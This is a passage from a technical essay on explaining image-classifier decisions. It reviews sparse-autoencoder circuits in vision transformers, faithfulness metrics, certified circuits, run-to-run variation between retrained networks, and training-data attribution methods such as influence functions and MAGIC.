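Here x is the list of activations at one position in the picture, such as the 768 numbers for one patch in a transformer. The matrix W₁ turns them into a score for each of several thousand features. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W₂ holds one direction per feature and turns the kept scores into x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and the constants b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The difference between x and x̂ is the remainder, the part of the activations that the features don't account for.

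This procedure doesn't specify which features the autoencoder should find, such as greenness or wheels, so people have to name them afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the largest effort of this kind for vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of three transformers: CLIP, one trained with ImageNet labels, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They then annotated 200 features in each of 11 layers per transformer, or 6,600 in all.

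The features followed the usual progression from colours and lines to objects, but some were more specific than the one-word labels that earlier researchers gave units. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell within a single patch. A feature in a middle layer responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. Other features responded to positions in the frame, and some responded to curves at particular angles, much like the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

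To check whether features are easier to interpret than units, Kim and colleagues rated examples of both without knowing which was which. Sixteen students with no background in the field also rated them. Both groups found the features clearer in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

### Tracing a label back through the layers

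The residual replacement model is a simplified copy of a transformer in which features and remainders stand in for the residual stream at every layer. To explain a photograph's label, a program estimates how much each feature affected the label by way of each feature in the next layer:

effect of u through d = (slope of the score with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

Here u is the earlier feature's activation in this photograph, u′ is its median activation over the dataset, and d is the later feature's activation. The score is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 2.5 and a median of 0. If raising the "green" feature by 1 raises a "green fruit" feature by 0.4, and raising the "green fruit" feature by 1 raises the score by 0.8, the effect is 0.8 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.8.

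The program then builds the circuit backwards:

1. In the last layer, it keeps the k features with the largest effect on the score.
2. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's effects through the features it has already kept, and keeps the k features with the largest totals.
3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the first layer.

Earlier methods ranked each feature by its total effect on everything that came later, whether or not it acted through the rest of the circuit. Counting only the effects that act through the rest of the circuit improved the circuits, and correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, improved them much more. The program also averages each feature over all the patches in the image, which makes it about 200 times faster, so a circuit takes a few seconds.

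### A Granny Smith and a freight car

Kim and colleagues kept three features per layer in the circuit for a photograph that the label-trained transformer classified as "Granny Smith". In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consisted mainly of features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9 and remained the most important one up to the label.

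This is closer than a heatmap of the apple to an answer that people would accept, because it names properties as well as a place and puts them in an order that the network's layers follow. However, it doesn't explain why the label was "Granny Smith" rather than any particular alternative, because the score compares the class with the average of all classes. Explaining why the network didn't choose "orange" would require tracing the difference between the "Granny Smith" and "orange" logits. The method should allow this, since it can trace any score, and Kim and colleagues also used it to trace what activates a single curve feature.

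The second case is a freight car. In the last layer, its circuit has a "freight car" feature, which depends on features for graffiti, containers and wheels in the previous layer. Graffiti is a spurious cue that is common on freight cars in ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues repeated this for seven classes in which earlier researchers had found spurious cues. The others included "hummingbird", which often appears with bird feeders, and "koala", which appears with eucalyptus. For each class, they used the circuit of one photograph to pick out the feature for the spurious cue, then removed that feature from the network. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy and on separation, which is the chance that a random photograph of the class scores higher than a random photograph with only the cue. SpuFix corrects for such cues by analysing all the training images of a class.

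| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing the features cut the share of pairs ordered wrongly by about a third, from 14.6% to 9.6%. This is good evidence that the features affect the labels and that a feature found in one photograph matters in others of its class.

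The seven classes supply only 350 of the 50,000 validation images, so a fall of 0.001 in overall accuracy, or 50 images, could hide a considerable loss on those classes. The researchers also knew which cues to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would notice an unknown cue in a circuit or mistake a harmless feature for a spurious one.

The result shows that graffiti tends to raise the freight-car score for the category in general, but not whether the original photograph would have lost its label without the graffiti feature. That depends on the photograph's margin, and one could find out by removing the feature and running the network on this photograph alone.

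### How faithful is a circuit of three features?

To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues kept the features in a circuit, set the others to their median activations, and calculated how much of the original score remained:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no circuit) ÷ (full score − score with no circuit)

If the full score is 10, the score with no circuit is 2 and the score with the circuit is 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 75%. They also measured how strongly the parts of a circuit affect one another by removing its features from one layer and calculating how far the activations of its features in later layers fell. The table gives the average percentages for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

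| | Label-trained | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness, units | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Fall in later features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Fall in later features, random circuit | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

Features have a large advantage over units, but each figure summarises eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them. For a layer with 3,000 features, the sizes would be 0, 3, 6, 15, 30, 60, 150, 300, 600, 1,500 and 3,000. The figure of 94.1% therefore does not describe the circuits for the apple and the freight car. Kim and colleagues interpret circuits with three features per layer but report no separate faithfulness figure for that size.

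The summary, which is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, would hardly reveal a failure at that size. If the sizes are to scale, the range from 1,500 to 3,000 features covers half of the curve's width, and a method that recovered nothing until it had every feature would still score 25%. Random circuits of units scored 24.9%, 24.7% and 25.0%, which strongly suggests that the researchers calculated the area this way. On the same scale, a method that recovered none of the score with 60 features per layer and all of it with 150 would score 96.5%, which is better than the published result.

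Real circuits probably improve more gradually, and three well-chosen features may recover a good part of the score, but the published average isn't evidence that they do.

The fall of about 54% in later features has the same problem, since it is also an average over sizes. Even taken at face value, it means that when the researchers removed a circuit's earlier features, its later ones kept nearly half of their activation, so something outside the circuit was sustaining them.

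### What the circuit leaves out

Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the Granny Smith circuit, this unexplained part seems to matter a good deal between layers 8 and 9, where the feature for Granny Smith apples first appears. The step from "round fruit" to "Granny Smith" therefore seems to depend partly on activity that the autoencoders' features don't capture.

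Averaging over patches removes information about where things are. A picture of a green apple in front of a grey wall and a picture of a grey ball on a green lawn could have the same average greenness and roundness, though only the first contains a round green object. The network itself can distinguish them because it processes each patch separately and retains the patches' positions.

The circuit also leaves out the attention steps. The slopes pass through these steps, so the numbers include their effects. Attention must have carried information about the apple from its patches to the class token, because the logits come from that token alone, but the circuit doesn't show when this happened or which patches mattered. Kim and colleagues leave this to future work.

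They do provide evidence that the early parts of a circuit are specific to the photograph rather than to the class. In larger circuits, with 100 features per layer, two photographs of the same class shared more features in late layers than in early ones. They also warn that averaging circuits over a class may not produce anything meaningful, because images of one class "may rely on different pathways for prediction". This supports the argument that two photographs can get the same label because of different properties, although shared features don't show how much each feature contributed.

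### Removing one feature

If a feature is the reason for a label, removing it should at least reduce the margin substantially. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study of aircraft, suggests that this often doesn't happen. Sharma trained a convolutional network that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last maps. Sharma then chose eight features that seemed to have clear meanings, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

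| Change | Average fall in margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the region around the patch | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random region of the same size | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Removing the feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Removing a random feature everywhere | 0.001 | 0% |

The features located important regions, and removing them had more effect than removing random features. But no single feature was necessary, even in the pictures where it was most active. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for a label being spread over many features and positions. Blurring the landing gear disrupts every feature that responds to it, along with anything else in the region, while removing one feature leaves the others in place.

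Eight hand-picked features from one layer of one network can't show that this is typical. In Kim and colleagues' work on spurious cues, by contrast, removing one feature per class clearly improved separation. The two results are compatible, because a small shift in many scores can change how often pairs are ranked in the wrong order without changing most labels. Still, the aircraft study suggests that finding "landing gear" in a list of active features isn't enough to conclude that the label depended on it, which has to be tested by removing the feature and measuring the margin.

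### Are the names right?

An explanation such as "green, then round, then Granny Smith" also depends on whether people have named the features correctly. Naming a feature from the images that activate it most strongly can mislead, because those images often share more than one thing. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared this method with another. In the second method, they gave a chat model a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to the activations inside its image network, and asked the model what it could see.

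For one feature, naming from the most activating images gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank-picture method described dense, thin branches with small dark berries. The birds were apparently in the images only because birds sit on branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features in each model on which the two methods differed most. When they used heatmaps to mark where each feature was active, naming from images mislabelled 125 background features as animals in each of two models. When they hid everything outside the active area, this happened for only 23 features in one model and 19 in the other.

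These features were deliberately chosen as the worst cases, and the blank-picture method did worse than naming from images on most of the other measures. But the same error could easily affect a circuit. If the feature labelled "graffiti" actually responded to painted metal, the circuit's connections and numbers would still be correct, but a reader would wrongly expect a painted wagon without graffiti to get a lower score.

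In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried to test automatically whether features make sense to people. A language model reads captions of patches from five images that strongly activate a feature and guesses what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this guess to predict the feature's activation on patches of ten other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The researchers checked the scores in a user study. Several standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, including how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few features it uses, correlated neither with these scores nor with one another. So accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything to people.

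### Different features from different runs

Autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from a language model shared only about 30% of their features. The same year, Thomas Fel and colleagues reported similar instability in vision models and reduced it by restricting the directions that an autoencoder can learn.

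Two circuits for the same photograph could therefore contain different features, such as "graffiti" in one and "bright paint" and "large letters" in the other. Both could accurately describe the same activations, just as a street address and coordinates can describe the same place. They conflict only if they lead to different predictions about what would happen if something changed. But if both are accurate, we cannot call either list of features the network's own.

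Cut-offs can also make slope-based estimates wrong. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features per patch, and the top three scores are 5.0, 1.2 and 1.1. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, to 1.0. The third feature then replaces the second, so the second feature's activation falls from 1.2 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 1.1. A slope calculated before the change would predict only a fall of 0.2 in the second feature's activation.

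Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature in small language models changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair of layers, the usual slope-based prediction of the new activations had a median error of 74% of the true change. Reapplying the cut-off to the predicted scores reduced that error to 12%. Li also found that when a graph of connections is carried over from one training run to another, much of what it loses involves features just below the cut-off.

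The correction nevertheless made predictions of how the language model's output would change less accurate. When a feature crosses the cut-off, the autoencoder's reconstruction jumps more than the model's activations do, so the autoencoder itself causes some of the reshuffling. Kim and colleagues use autoencoders with the same kind of cut-off, but they average over patches and correct their slopes, so these errors may differ in size for image classifiers.

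### Several circuits for one photograph

Even with fixed features, more than one circuit can pass the usual tests. Suppose a "freight car" feature is fully active when at least two of "graffiti", "container" and "wheel" are active, and zero otherwise. In a photograph with all three, any pair is enough to activate it fully, and removing any pair reduces it to zero because only one feature remains. All three pairs therefore pass both tests perfectly, although each omits a feature that is just as important as the ones it includes.

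Class circuits have a similar problem, since searches on different samples of photographs find partly different connections. For a single photograph, one can at least describe all the alternatives. In this example, "any two of these three" is a short and accurate explanation, but the tracing method would instead report whichever features ranked highest.

A search for circuits can also create one that the network had not learned. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier work in which selecting parts of a network with random weights produced good results on vision tasks. In such a case, the selection takes the place of training. The risk is greatest when a program selects circuits by performance from a huge number of candidates.

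The result of a faithfulness test also depends on what researchers do with the parts outside the circuit. Kim and colleagues set them to their medians, while other researchers set them to zero or replace them with activations from another picture. Another LessWrong post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, argues from experiments on language models that such choices change which task the circuit appears to perform. A high score under one rule therefore does not guarantee a high score under another.

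### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem that circuits change with the sample of photographs. Its method works with any program that uses a set of photographs of one class to find a circuit. The method deletes each photograph with a probability of 60%, runs the program on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times, starting from the full set each time. A part of the network belongs to the certified circuit only if the results show, with 99.9% confidence, that more than 95% of such runs would include it.

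This rule limits how much one photograph can matter. Suppose someone swaps one photograph for another. In 60% of searches, the deletion would have removed it anyway, so the swap can affect at most 40% of them. A part that more than 95% of searches include would still appear in more than 55%, a majority. With two swaps, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of searches are certain to be unaffected, and the guarantee no longer holds. In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share of searches, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

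pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Covering more changes requires a higher deletion rate, so the search needs more photographs. In their largest tests, Anani and colleagues covered 59 changes.

The researchers tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in a 101-layer ResNet. They built the circuits from the network's own maps rather than autoencoder features, and set all maps outside a circuit to zero. The table shows each circuit's accuracy on photographs of its own class, using the best size for each type of circuit. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers usually get wrong.

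| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Share of maps kept (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 78% | 7% | 100% |
| Ordinary circuits | 83% | 60% | 70% |
| Certified circuits | 95% | 94% | 34% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes spurious cues. In the circuit for "digital watch", for example, the certified maps responded to watch faces and dials, while many that failed certification responded to hands and wrists. The conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't establish it because they come only from photographs of the class itself, as do those for the corgi circuits.

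The gap in accuracy between the circuits and the full network also limits what the circuits can explain. If a circuit is right about 94% of the ImageNet-A photographs and the full network about 7%, they must disagree on at least 87% of them. A circuit that correctly outputs "crocodile" can't explain why the network gave the same photograph another label, and these mislabelled photographs are the ones people would want explained. The method may still be a good way to build a better crocodile detector.

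It is reasonable to require a category-level explanation to be stable, because a circuit for crocodiles shouldn't depend on one photograph. But stability can be the wrong requirement for an explanation of a single image. If wrists appear in half of the photographs of watches, a map that responds to wrists may fail certification, even though it may have determined the label of a photograph in which a sleeve covers most of the watch.

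A guarantee for one photograph would instead have to cover changes to that photograph. Anani and colleagues point to concurrent work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, who prove that a given circuit stays faithful under every small change to its input. So far, such proofs have required too much computation to use beyond small networks and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

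## Explanations by training data and chance

Circuits and heatmaps describe a network whose weights are already fixed. Those weights depend partly on chance, because training starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in random order. Repeating the training with the same method and data produces a different network that is about as accurate but labels some pictures differently. So "why did this network label this picture 'dog'?" can also mean "why did this network label it 'dog' when others trained in the same way did not?"

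### How much retrained copies disagree

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The copies, which differed only by chance, averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, and the best was only 1.4 percentage points better than the worst. They differed far more on single images. 36.2% of the copies labelled one test image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. When Jordan trained for twice as long, two copies typically gave different labels to 5.19% of the test images.

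A tiny change to one starting weight can produce this disagreement. Jordan repeated a run with the same random numbers but multiplied one starting weight by 1.001, and the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the images. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already found that changing a single bit of the starting weights was enough, and that training for longer did not make the results more stable.

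The copies' errors are also nearly independent. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of copies got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of copies would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from this kind of prediction by more than two percentage points. If some copies relied on snow and others on fur, a copy that mislabelled one snowy picture would tend to mislabel others, and the prediction would fail for pairs of snowy pictures. There is almost no sign of such groups of copies on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

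Networks trained the same way can differ more in accuracy on unusual pictures than on ordinary ones. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the noise from the limited set of test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for photographs like those in the training set and 0.257 for sketches of the same classes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. They argue that such models can behave very differently on the data they are used on, and Jordan's result on sketches is a mild case of this.

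In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) give the best image-by-image breakdown for ImageNet photographs. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 that differed in aspects such as random starting weights, data order, optimiser and design. All 13 labelled 48.2% of the validation images correctly, and all 13 mislabelled 14.3%. For the remaining 37.5%, the outcome depended on the network. Eleven very different models, including CLIP and a vision transformer, gave a similar split, with 42.5% of images labelled correctly by only some of the models.

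Error consistency between the ResNet variants was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. At 69% accuracy, that means one network is right and the other wrong on about 13% of photographs. Changing the design made hardly more difference than letting the hardware round numbers unpredictably, so a good part of the apparent difference between designs may be ordinary variation between runs. When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which the models agreed, error consistency dropped, in many cases almost to zero. Some drop was inevitable because they removed only cases of agreement.

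Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of a network for each of 20 combinations of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. Within each combination, the copies started from the same ImageNet-trained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In all but one combination, no copy was significantly less accurate than the best one. Yet the share of images on which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports conflicting labels for up to about half of the images in some settings.

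These shares depend on how many copies one trains. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of giving an image an unusual label. The chance of a disagreement is then about 2% with two copies, but about 40% with 50. So even if half of the images are unstable across many copies, any two copies may disagree on far fewer. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the copies disagreed mainly on particular images, and they all made some of the same errors.

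### Sixty copies out of a hundred

Suppose a hundred retrained copies of a network classify the same photograph of a husky. Sixty label it "dog" and forty label it "wolf". We want to explain one of the sixty.

The recipe and the training photographs explain why "dog" is the more likely label. They could also explain why copies trained differently would produce that label more or less often. If only five in a hundred copies trained on other photographs would label the picture "dog", the choice of photographs would account for most of the gap. But the recipe and photographs can't explain why this copy labels the picture "dog" rather than "wolf", because the same training also produced the forty copies that label it "wolf". Similarly, Jones's syphilis can't explain why he developed paresis when most untreated syphilis patients never do.

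Margins separate the effect of the recipe and data from the effect of chance more clearly than labels do. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) recommends comparing the margin, or gap between logits, across runs instead of just the labels. Suppose the margin of "dog" over "wolf" is normally distributed across the copies, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. About 60% of copies will then have a positive margin. If this copy's margin is 0.8, then 0.3 of it is the average for this recipe and data, and the other 0.5 is specific to this run.

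The run's random numbers caused the remaining 0.5, in the sense that the same numbers would produce the same network again, but they don't give a useful explanation of it. Nobody could follow how a particular shuffle of the photographs led to the label. And since a change of 0.1% in one weight can alter the outcome, knowing what this set of random numbers did barely helps predict what a slightly different set would have done.

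The choice of training images also depends partly on chance. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the data collectors could have drawn a different sample, which would have led to a different model. Training a hundred copies on one fixed dataset therefore shows only some of the ways the label could have been different.

The 60 to 40 split indicates how far to trust the label, though it doesn't explain it. Jordan builds on a 2021 finding by Yiding Jiang and colleagues that, among test images labelled "cat" by 30–40% of copies, roughly 30–40% are cats. If the same holds here, about 60% of pictures with this split between "dog" and "wolf" show dogs. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is also the probability that two random copies disagree. This is why the rate of disagreement between copies is usually close to their error rate.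 The rule is only approximate, since all the copies sometimes agree on a wrong label.

### Leaving out a training image

The part of the label that does depend on the data raises a further question: which data? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observe that most methods explain how a fixed model leads to a prediction, and ask instead where the model came from. Their counterfactual is to leave out one training image, retrain, and see what changes. Doing this for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take 1.28 million training runs, so they estimate the result with a formula from statistics called an influence function:

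change in the test image's loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here n is the number of training images. The list g_train holds the slope of the left-out image's loss for each weight, and g_test holds the corresponding slopes for the image whose label we want to explain. The table H holds the curvatures of the average training loss, which are how quickly its slopes change as the weights change.

At the end of training, the weights sit at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the pulls of all the training images cancel out. Removing one image upsets this balance, and the weights move until the remaining pulls cancel again. They move further in a shallow valley than in a steep one, so the formula divides by the curvature.

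For an invented network with a single weight, let n = 100, H = 2, g_train = −3 and g_test = −4. Removing the training image moves the weight by (1/100) × (−3 ÷ 2) = −0.015. The test image's loss therefore changes by −4 × −0.015 = +0.06, which means the training image had been lowering it. Replacing g_test with the slopes of the margin explains the margin instead of the loss.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, which training has reached. None of this is true of an ordinary ReLU network. Koh and Liang found that the formula still worked fairly well on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Its predictions for the 100 most influential training images correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. But the network had only 2,616 weights and used smooth units instead of ReLUs. They also continued training from the existing weights after removing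 an image, which avoided most of the variation between runs.

In their best-known example, two classifiers learned to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. Both correctly labelled a photograph of a clownfish, but they drew on quite different training images to do so. One was a simple method that compares pixels, and the images that helped it most had similar pixels to the clownfish photograph. The other was an Inception network in which only the last layer was retrained. The two images that helped it most shared the distinctive look of clownfish, but some photographs of dogs were also among the most helpful.

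Koh and Liang also used influence functions to choose training images to tamper with. Altering one of the 1,800 images, too slightly for anyone to see, was enough to reverse the label of 57% of the test images that the Inception network had got right, when they attacked each separately. With ten altered images, they could reverse all but one of the 591. A single training image can evidently decide a label, at least when the training set is small and only the last layer learns from it. (The rest of the network had already learned from ImageNet, the source of these photographs, so removing an image from the 1,800 would not remove everything it had contributed.)

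### Images recognised thanks to one other image

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided the formula by retraining. They trained 2,000 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Any given training image was therefore present in about 1,400 runs and absent from about 600. The influence of training image i on test image j is

share of runs with i that label j correctly − share of runs without i that label j correctly

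If 1,190 of the 1,400 networks trained with the image label the test picture correctly, and 360 of the 600 trained without it do, the influence is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The same 2,000 networks can be used for every pair of images, which keeps the computation manageable. The influence of a training image on its own label measures memorisation. If networks label a picture correctly only when they have trained on it, they have memorised its label and could not have worked it out from the other images.

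Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They ran the same search on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs.

| | Digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
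| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| As a share of all test images | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images with just one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

To check that the influence was real, they removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, while accuracy on the rest hardly changed. This is strong evidence that networks recognise some images largely because they were trained on one or a few particular other images.

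Some of these cases are artefacts, since pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of those showed different scenes that looked very similar, such as two objects of an unusual type in the same pose. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to a long tail of rare varieties in photographs. If the training set has only one example of a variety, the network has to memorise it to recognise the next one. This fits the heavy tail of rare cases that Lillicrap and Kording expected, and makes it possible to measure the size of part of that tail.

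An influence of 0.25 still describes a tendency across training runs. In the invented case, 85% of runs succeed with the training image and 60% succeed without it, so most of the successful runs didn't need it. If adding the image never turns a success into a failure, 25 of every 85 successful runs, or about 29%, succeed because of it. The figures don't show whether the network we want to explain is one of them.

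For 97% of the ImageNet test images, the search found no single training image with this much influence. The network's labels for these images presumably depend on many training images, each with little influence. The search also considered only pairs of training and test images from the same class, so it could not find, for example, a training photograph of a husky labelled "wolf" that caused the network to mislabel later huskies.

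Retraining only the last layer fails as a way to estimate influence, though it would take much less compute. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang counted 18,099 memorised training images when they retrained the whole network, and 38 when they retrained only the last layer. Most memorisation evidently takes place in the earlier layers.

### Predicting an average and predicting one network

If many training images each contribute a little, an explanation has to add up their effects. *Datamodels* (2022) does this with a simple formula for each test image:

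predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images included

A program finds the weights by training many networks on random subsets and fitting the formula to the results. To test it, the researchers trained 100 networks on each new subset of CIFAR-10 and averaged their margins. The predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. It is surprising that a process as complicated as training is so nearly additive, but the formula predicts the average result, and a single network's margin may differ from it.

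Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why a method of this kind can't do better for a single network when the random numbers vary. If the prediction uses only the data, its expected error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average over copies)² + variance over copies

A better method can shrink the first part but not the second. In the husky example, the margin has a standard deviation of 1.2 between copies, so even a perfect method's estimate for a single copy would typically be off by more than the margin itself.

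They therefore keep the network's starting weights, the data order and every other random choice fixed, and ask instead how this particular run would have turned out with different training images, a question that has a definite answer. To estimate it, their program, MAGIC, gives every training image a weight of 1 in the loss, then works backwards through every step of training to find how a small change in each image's weight would affect the final result for the test image. If the slopes of the margin with respect to the weights of three training images are 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, the program predicts that leaving out all three would lower the margin by 0.06.

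Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by repeatedly removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The comparison is slightly unfair to those methods, which aim to predict the average over trained copies of a network rather than the result of one particular run. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more images are removed, because it extrapolates linearly from a small change to a large one. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, report somewhat lower scores for MAGIC on CIFAR-10, 0.909 with 1% of the images removed and 0.778 with 5%. *Bergson* (2026), a library of attribution programs, reproduced scores close to the original ones on a language model.

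Working backwards through a training run takes three to five times as long as the training itself, or about 15 minutes per test image for this small network. For a network that took a week to train, explaining one label would take about a month. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many test images. A single backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of test images, so a limited number of well-chosen mixtures can give approximate influences for all the images.

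The bigger limitation is that training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight of an image must have a small and steady effect on the result. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard recipes are not smooth, and that no simple method can then predict the effects. In Jordan's experiment, altering one starting weight by 0.1% changed 5% of the labels. Removing a training image may do the same, for reasons that have nothing to do with what the image shows. Researchers can often modify a recipe to make it smooth, or start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, when the process is more stable. But the first approach explains only a network trained in a special way, and the second leaves out whatever the earliest images contributed. For an ordinary network that someone else has already trained, rerunning the training may be the only way to find out what it would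 have done without a particular image.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take the opposite approach and treat the trained network as a random draw. In their view, a training image influences the whole distribution of possible results, and the average alone can miss this. In an experiment with handwritten digits, removing some training images changed the variance of the output a lot but the average very little. A change in variance alone could affect how often an image gets a particular label. If removing a photograph left the husky's average margin at 0.3 but halved the standard deviation to 0.6, the share of copies of the network that label the husky "dog" would rise from 60% to 69%.

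Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against a common criticism. Earlier researchers had found that the formula failed to predict the effect of removing a single image and retraining. They reply that this effect is usually tiny compared with the variation between runs, so even a correct prediction would look wrong. One would need roughly 38,000 copies of the network trained with an image, and as many without it, to detect reliably that removing it lowers the share of "dog" labels from 60% to 59%. They also prove that, under certain conditions, working backwards through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence function, even when the loss has many low points. This removes the least realistic of the old assumptions, but it doesn't make the scores from one run dependable. *f-INE* (2025) found that three popular methods, including influence functions,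 gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

### What the history of a network explains

Suppose data attribution works perfectly for the husky, and shows that the network would have labelled it "wolf" if one training photograph, of another husky on a sofa, had been missing. This would explain how training led the network to label the picture "dog" rather than "wolf", and someone could check the claim. But we still wouldn't know whether the network responded to the fur, the collar or something in the background, since the two photographs may share all of these.

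How a network computes a label does not determine which training photographs led to that label, nor do the photographs determine the computation. If someone typed the same weights into a file by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of their curve detector, the resulting network would compute every label in the same way. Every faithful heatmap or circuit would also be the same, but no training photograph would have had any part in it. Two copies of a network could also give the label "dog" because of the same training photograph but compute it from different features.

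The what-if statements also concern different changes. Someone who knows which training photographs mattered can say what would have happened with a different training set, but not what will happen if the husky turns its head. Influential images can suggest a hypothesis about how the network would respond to a change like that. The clownfish that helped Koh and Liang's network suggest that it responded to the fish's markings, which could be tested by painting over them, though the helpful dogs don't suggest such a specific hypothesis.

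The explanation people need depends on what they intend to do. An engineer who wants to stop a network from calling huskies wolves may learn most from its training history, which can lead to a mislabelled photograph that someone can correct. A photographer who asks whether a network's success depends on her pictures also needs the training history. A user who wants to know whether the same network will be right about the next husky needs to know what it responds to, and has to look at the picture and the network's internal features.

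A patient whose scan a network has labelled "malignant" may most urgently need to know whether an equally good network would have labelled it "benign". Researchers can check this by retraining the network and comparing the copies' labels, without explaining how any of the copies works. Lockfisch and colleagues propose using several copies together and referring the scan to a doctor when too few of them agree. In their experiments, this made the labels more accurate and more stable, though it can't catch errors that all the copies share.

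## Networks built to give reasons for each label

Heatmaps, circuits and lists of influential photographs are attempts to explain networks built mainly for accuracy. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for decisions such as medical diagnoses and prison sentences, people should instead build models that are understandable from the start.

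### Rudin's argument and some objections

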